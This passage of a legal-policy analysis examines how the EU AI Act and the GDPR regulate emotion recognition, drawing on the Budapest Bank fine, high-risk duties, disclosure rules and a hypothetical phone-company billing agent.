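The company could argue that Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system by its purpose, and that the assistant's purpose is to answer questions. It could add that the employer learns nothing about her. A regulator could reply that the assistant treats her differently because of something very like an emotion, and that the ban applies to any use of a system to infer emotions, whether or not the system reports them. The Commission's examples don't settle which argument is right.

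The answer may depend on what the assistant does. If it tells her "You sound upset", it has expressed an inference about her emotions, which her manager may be able to read in the transcript. If it only slows down, as it might for anyone on a noisy line, a regulator would have trouble proving that it had inferred an emotion, and she would have much less to fear from it. The company could avoid most of the risk by turning off the tone setting for staff and instructing the assistant not to comment on how they sound. The model would still receive their tone, so the company would need to test whether the model's behaviour had changed.

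### Budapest Bank

Hungary's data protection authority dealt with a similar system before the AI Act existed. Budapest Bank recorded its customer-service calls and used software to search them for keywords and estimate the speakers' emotional state. The bank used the results to decide which customers to call back, according to Technology's Legal Edge. The bank also used them to rate the work of the employees who handled the calls, according to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine*.

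The authority learned of the analysis during another investigation and opened a separate case in 2021. In 2022 it fined the bank 250 million forints (about €670,000), its highest fine up to then. Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022) reports that the bank had no valid legal basis, had not weighed its interests against people's rights, and lacked adequate safeguards. EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* explains that the bank also had not clearly told customers about the analysis. The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions, and a court later upheld the decision, according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025).

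The authority's reasoning about employees anticipated recital 44. It said that the bank needed to assess their interests separately from customers' interests because employees are subordinate to the bank and therefore vulnerable. The Hungarian decision, made under the GDPR, protected customers as well as staff, whereas Article 5(1)(f) would protect only the staff. But under the GDPR, a bank with better safeguards and a better legal argument might have been able to justify the analysis. Under the AI Act, neither would make it legal to score employees' emotions for performance reviews. The authority had treated the voice data as ordinary personal data. *EU law and emotion data* (Häuselmann et al., 2023) argues that the GDPR protects emotion data incompletely because it doesn't list them among its specially protected categories.

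No regulator appears to have announced a fine under Article 5(1)(f) by early December 2026. Denmark's digital agency announced in September that it had completed its first inspections of companies, including in telemarketing, for compliance with the Act's prohibitions (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). The lack of fines doesn't show that employers are obeying the ban. Employees can't complain about software they don't know is scoring them, and member states had until August 2025 to appoint the authorities that would investigate.

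### Too narrow or too broad

Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition* points out an inconsistency in the Act, which expresses serious doubts about the science but leaves emotion recognition legal in most settings. Amnesty International (2025) asked the Dutch authorities to ban it wherever human rights are at stake. EPIC, an American privacy group, told the Dutch regulator that the technology is categorically flawed.

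One defence of limiting the ban to work and education is that customers can usually go elsewhere, while employees and students can't easily leave. Emotion recognition outside the ban is still subject to the Act's high-risk and disclosure rules, and the separate bans on harmful manipulation may apply. A general ban would also block some uses that people want, such as glasses that help autistic children. These are reasonable grounds for treating shops differently from workplaces, but not for exempting police stations and borders. An asylum seeker has even less power to refuse than an employee, and a misreading could do them far more harm. If unequal power justifies the ban, the EU has at least as strong a reason to extend it to asylum interviews.

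Others think the ban prevents useful applications. BABL AI's *Dutch Regulators Call for Clarity on AI Emotion Recognition Ban* reports that some respondents to the Dutch regulator saw benefits in monitoring stress or personalising lessons. For example, a school in the EU couldn't require students to use the version of AutoTutor that responded to boredom and frustration, because it read their faces and posture. But tutoring software can still look for confusion in what students write, and a student can choose to use an emotion-reading tutor at home. There is also little evidence that reading faces adds much to learning.

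The ban has no exception for consent. Consent at work is often doubtful, as it was for the call-centre staff who had to accept emotion tracking to keep their jobs. Still, the ban may seem paternalistic towards an employee who would like to know when she sounds tense.

That reply doesn't cover people who work for themselves. The Commission's definition of a workplace includes self-employment, so a freelance interpreter who used software that warned her when she sounded nervous might be breaking the law, even though no employer has power over her. The Commission's exemption for personal training would probably protect her, but that exemption isn't in the Act.

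## What the EU requires everywhere else

Outside work and education, the AI Act generally lets companies infer people's emotions, so a phone company in the EU may score its customers' voices. But Annex III of the Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use (point 1(c)), along with credit scoring and the screening of job applicants. The medical and safety uses that are exempt from the workplace ban are high-risk too. High-risk uses carry detailed duties, most of which start in December 2027. The phone company already has to tell callers about the scoring and comply with the GDPR.

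### What providers and deployers have to do

Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market. It has to identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and keep doing so for as long as the system is in use. Its training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. It also has to check the data for biases, write technical documentation, ensure the system keeps logs automatically, and state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured.

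The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people need to understand its limits, avoid trusting it too readily, and be able to overrule or stop it. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every output, which would be impractical for an agent that takes two million calls a year. A supervisor who can see the scores, listen to a sample of calls, and switch the scoring off might be enough.

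If the phone company buys a finished system, it is the deployer. It must follow the instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the system, monitor how it performs, and keep the logs for at least six months unless data protection law provides otherwise. If the system makes or helps make decisions about customers, the company must also tell them it is using a high-risk system on them.

The logs conflict with the privacy argument for an agent that doesn't keep its estimates. A regulator needs some record of a wrongful transfer to investigate it, but a file of dated anger scores is a history of the caller's moods. The company could reduce the conflict by logging, under a call number, that a score triggered a transfer, and keeping the score out of the customer's record.

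Providers assess their own compliance for most uses in Annex III, but biometric systems are an exception. Under Article 43, a provider of emotion recognition may assess itself only if it has fully applied the EU's technical standards or, where those are missing, common specifications from the European Commission. Otherwise an independent body has to examine its documentation and quality management. Most of the standards don't exist yet, so providers may need that outside check.

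### Which products count

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give five examples of high-risk emotion recognition:

- police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture" to predict whether someone will fight
- software that measures players' excitement or frustration so that a game company can improve its game
- cameras that look for aggressive moods in a concert crowd
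- call-centre software that infers customers' emotions, whether to compile satisfaction statistics or to decide when to pass a caller to a human
- a smartwatch that uses voice and heart rate to tell wearers their mood and suggest how to improve it

The smartwatch is the most surprising of these, because the wearer may be the only person who sees the results. The Commission considers that irrelevant because it regards inferring someone's emotions as intrusive in itself. As under the workplace ban, detecting an "angry attitude" counts as emotion recognition, but warning a drowsy driver or analysing typed text doesn't.

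A company also cannot avoid the emotion recognition category by splitting a system into parts. Suppose one program reports only that a caller has raised his voice, and the phone company's agent treats that as anger and transfers him. Detecting a raised voice is not emotion recognition by itself, but the European Commission would assess linked components together, including those of AI agents. If the agent instead asked whether the line was noisy, nothing in the system would infer an emotion. The law firm Hogan Lovells advises companies to consider carefully whether a state they infer counts as an emotion or intention.

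The draft gives less guidance on general-purpose models. Its section on emotion recognition mentions AI companions, which can be high-risk if their makers intend them to infer emotions from voice or video calls, but it has no example of a general voice model that adapts to a speaker's tone. Classification depends on the provider's stated purpose, so a model sold for general conversation is not high-risk merely because it could answer the question "Does this caller sound angry?"

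The phone company takes on much more responsibility if it asks the model that question on every call. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk counts as the provider. It would then have to document and test a system whose training data it has never seen. The original maker normally has to help, but not if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. So it may be legally simpler for the company to buy a product designed for emotion recognition than to add a line of instructions to a general model.

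Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do only minor tasks, such as sorting documents, but never those that profile people. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal aspects of someone, such as their behaviour or reliability, so scoring a caller's anger probably counts. The Commission's draft leaves open whether some emotion recognition is exempt, but its later guidelines on disclosure treat all of it as high-risk unless it is banned.

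According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the consultation on the draft closed on 23 July, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December 2026.

### Why the main duties start in December 2027

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards on how providers should comply, and the Commission was late with its guidance. More than 110 EU-based businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

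The amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, delayed the duties for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), timeline updated in October 2026). It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline (National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026)). By October, the standards bodies had published one of the missing standards, on quality management.

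Article 111 exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin unless their design later changes significantly, though stricter rules apply to systems meant for public authorities. A seller could therefore avoid the duties by releasing a product in November 2027 and leaving it unchanged. Voice products change too quickly for this to work for long. Google, for example, replaces the models behind its voice service about once a year, and a new model could well count as a significant change.

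The Omnibus didn't delay Article 50(3), which requires deployers to tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition. That duty has applied since 2 August 2026, regardless of when the system was first sold. The phone company therefore has to disclose its emotion software, but the AI Act won't require anyone to have tested that software for accuracy or bias until December 2027.

### What the caller has to hear

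The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, which it approved on 20 July 2026, explain the notice required by Article 50(3). A company must tell people that they are exposed to an operating emotion recognition system, but it doesn't have to tell them why it uses the system or what happens as a result.

Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, seems to expect a little more. The English version of its *AI systems for biometric categorisation and emotion recognition* tells deployers to explain how the system operates, but not why they use it. Article 50(3) refers to informing people "of the operation of the system", which could mean telling them that the system is in use or how it works.

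People must get the notice no later than their first exposure, in a form that is easy to notice, easy to understand and separate from other information. It can be written, spoken or an icon. A line in the terms of use or a page hidden under several menus is not enough. The duty covers everyone exposed, including children, and also applies if a company records calls and scores them later.

In the European Commission's example, a computer game shows a pop-up in the centre of the screen before it starts, telling the player that it records their face and captures their emotions. The guidelines have no separate example for a wearable device, but refer back to the draft on high-risk systems, which includes the smartwatch. It is unclear who would give the notice for the smartwatch, because the duty falls on deployers, and someone who wears a watch for private reasons isn't one. If the watch's maker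 runs the analysis itself, a regulator could treat the maker as the deployer. The wearer presumably knows what the watch does, so a notice would matter more to a friend whose voice it picks up.

The phone company's agent also needs to identify itself as AI. Article 50(1) requires providers to design systems so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious. For phone calls, the European Commission expects a spoken statement at the start, not just a tone or chime. An agent should also disclose whom it acts for. One announcement is usually enough. But the Commission thinks reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, such as complaints handling and conversations in which people may be distressed, and calls to the billing line could be both.

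The agent might open with a sentence that takes about five seconds: "I'm an AI assistant for your phone company, and I estimate your emotions from your voice." If the company leaves it out, it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaches of the high-risk duties. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, it is €60 million.

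### How the GDPR applies

To use emotion recognition lawfully, a company must tell callers about it and also have a legal basis under the GDPR for processing their voices. Budapest Bank had no such basis.

The GDPR defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act does because it addresses the particular risk of data that can identify a person. It generally forbids companies to use biometric data to identify people unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent. The European Commission explains that the AI Act is also meant to cover systems that use faces and voices for other purposes. So when a company scores a caller's voice for anger, the voice can be biometric data under the AI Act, while the score is ordinary personal data under the GDPR. If the software looks for depression, the result is health data, which the GDPR protects more strongly.

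For ordinary personal data, the company could ask for consent or rely on its "legitimate interests". The second option requires it to show that the scoring is necessary for a legitimate aim and that callers' interests don't outweigh that aim. Necessity may be hard to show, because an agent trying to find callers who need a human could ask them or use what they say about the bill. A caller may also object to processing based on legitimate interests, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

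The GDPR requires some of the details that the AI Act's notice leaves out. The company has to tell callers why it scores their voices, who receives the results and how long it keeps them. Callers can ask to see the data and have mistakes corrected. But the company can put many of these details in a privacy notice on its website, which few people read before they call. A company planning to score every caller would probably also have to assess the effects on people's rights before it starts.

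### The billing agent, action by action

The AI Act's main duties depend on whether the company infers an emotion from the caller's voice, and very little on what the company does next. Other laws distinguish more between those later actions.

| What the agent does | Emotion recognition? | Other law that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Slows down because he sounds angry | yes | GDPR: a legal basis for the scoring |
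| Transfers him because he sounds angry | yes | GDPR: a legal basis for the scoring |
| Offers a discount because he sounds angry | yes | GDPR: telling him the purpose |
| Presses a retention deal because he sounds tired | probably not | consumer law |
| Marks his record "hostile" | yes | GDPR: accuracy and storage |
| Refuses a refund because he sounds insincere | probably | contract law, and GDPR limits on automated decisions |
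| Offers more time because he says he can't pay | no | GDPR |

Slowing down is the mildest action in the table, yet it triggers the same high-risk duties as marking the customer's record. If a speech-to-speech model slows down without labelling or scoring his emotion, it is unclear whether the law applies, just as it is at work. With customers, however, the company can easily protect itself by giving the notice anyway. Full compliance would be harder from December 2027, because staff overseeing the agent would have no score to check.

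In the retention deal example, software that detects only that the caller is tired probably isn't an emotion recognition system, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state. The company could then time its offer to his exhaustion without any of the high-risk duties. A regulator might reply that sorting callers into "tired" and "alert" is biometric categorisation, which Article 50(3) also requires deployers to disclose. The emotion rules would clearly apply if the software detected that he was frustrated or dejected.

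Consumer law protects him better. A company that sells by phone has to tell the customer if it used automated decision-making to personalise the price. The customer usually has 14 days to withdraw from a contract made by phone, so he could cancel the deal if accepting it counts as making such a contract. The law on unfair commercial practices may also apply if the agent kept pressing him after he had refused.

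The word "hostile" in his record is a problem under the GDPR even if the agent was right at the time. Personal data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and the company may keep them only as long as it needs them. "Our software estimated anger on 3 March" would be more accurate, but the company would still have to explain why it needs that entry in June. He can ask for a copy of his data and dispute the entry, but he is unlikely to do so unless he suspects it exists.

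Refusing a customer a refund because he sounds insincere is the worst use of the software and probably the easiest to challenge. Whether he owes the money depends on the contract and what the company charged, not on his tone of voice. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The company might argue that a small refund isn't significant, but he could reply that refusing a valid claim has a legal effect.

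If the agent responds only to his words, neither the high-risk rules for emotion recognition nor the notice requirement applies. The company therefore has a reason to use the transcript where it can. This incentive is sensible because the words are often the better evidence, although a transcript can also reveal a great deal about him.

### Whether the duties answer the objections

The duties could reduce error, but the AI Act sets no minimum accuracy for emotion recognition and doesn't specify what a provider must compare its results with. A provider could therefore test its system only against raters' labels, which record the emotion the raters perceive. A regulator could object that the Act defines these systems as inferring people's *emotions*, and that raters' labels are sometimes wrong about what people feel. The technical standards that are still missing may settle this. If they accept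 raters' labels as correct, a system could comply fully and still be wrong about most of the callers it flags as distressed.

A caller's privacy depends on whether he can refuse to have his emotions estimated. Article 50(3) requires the company to tell him that the agent is doing this but gives him no right to stop it. Knowing about the estimate may lead him to perform for the software, as some monitored workers do. The GDPR's rights to refuse consent and to object are more useful to him, if the company lets him use them during the call.

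The notice does least to prevent manipulation. People learn from it that the agent estimates their emotions, but not that the company uses those estimates to time its offers. On Klenk's account, this influence would still be manipulative even if the company fully disclosed it. A provider's risk management might catch an agent that exploits vulnerable people, but it covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a bad phone contract may not count as one.

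Critics who want a wider ban argue that duties like these assume the technology basically works. In a 2021 joint opinion, the EU's two main data protection bodies called inferring emotions "highly undesirable" and wanted it prohibited, with exceptions such as health. Careful documentation doesn't make facial expressions a more reliable sign of emotion, and the European Commission's draft supports the critics' doubts about the technology, since it repeats the Act's own doubts about the science.

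The argument is most convincing for the police. Suppose the body camera had the same hit and false-alarm rates as the phone company's software, 70% and 15%, and 10 of every 1,000 people an officer met would fight. The camera would flag 7 of those 10 and about 149 of the other 990, so fewer than one flag in twenty would be right. Human oversight offers little protection when an officer has two seconds to decide whether to act on a flag. The person may not be told about the system either, because the duty to inform people in Article 50(3) exempts emotion recognition that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes, subject to safeguards. The Act also lists polygraphs and similar tools for police and border authorities as high-risk instead of banning them.

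It is easier to argue that the rules are excessive for the smartwatch. Someone who buys a watch to track his own moods has chosen to have them read, sees the result and can ignore it, yet its maker faces largely the same duties as the maker of the body camera. The duties would also apply to a small company selling glasses that name expressions for autistic children, which could struggle to pay for an outside assessment. Risk management can be lighter where the risks are smaller, but the documentation and assessment still cost money. A watch can also do harm if its maker sells the mood log or uses it to time advertisements. The law could restrict those uses and let people read their own moods with less paperwork.
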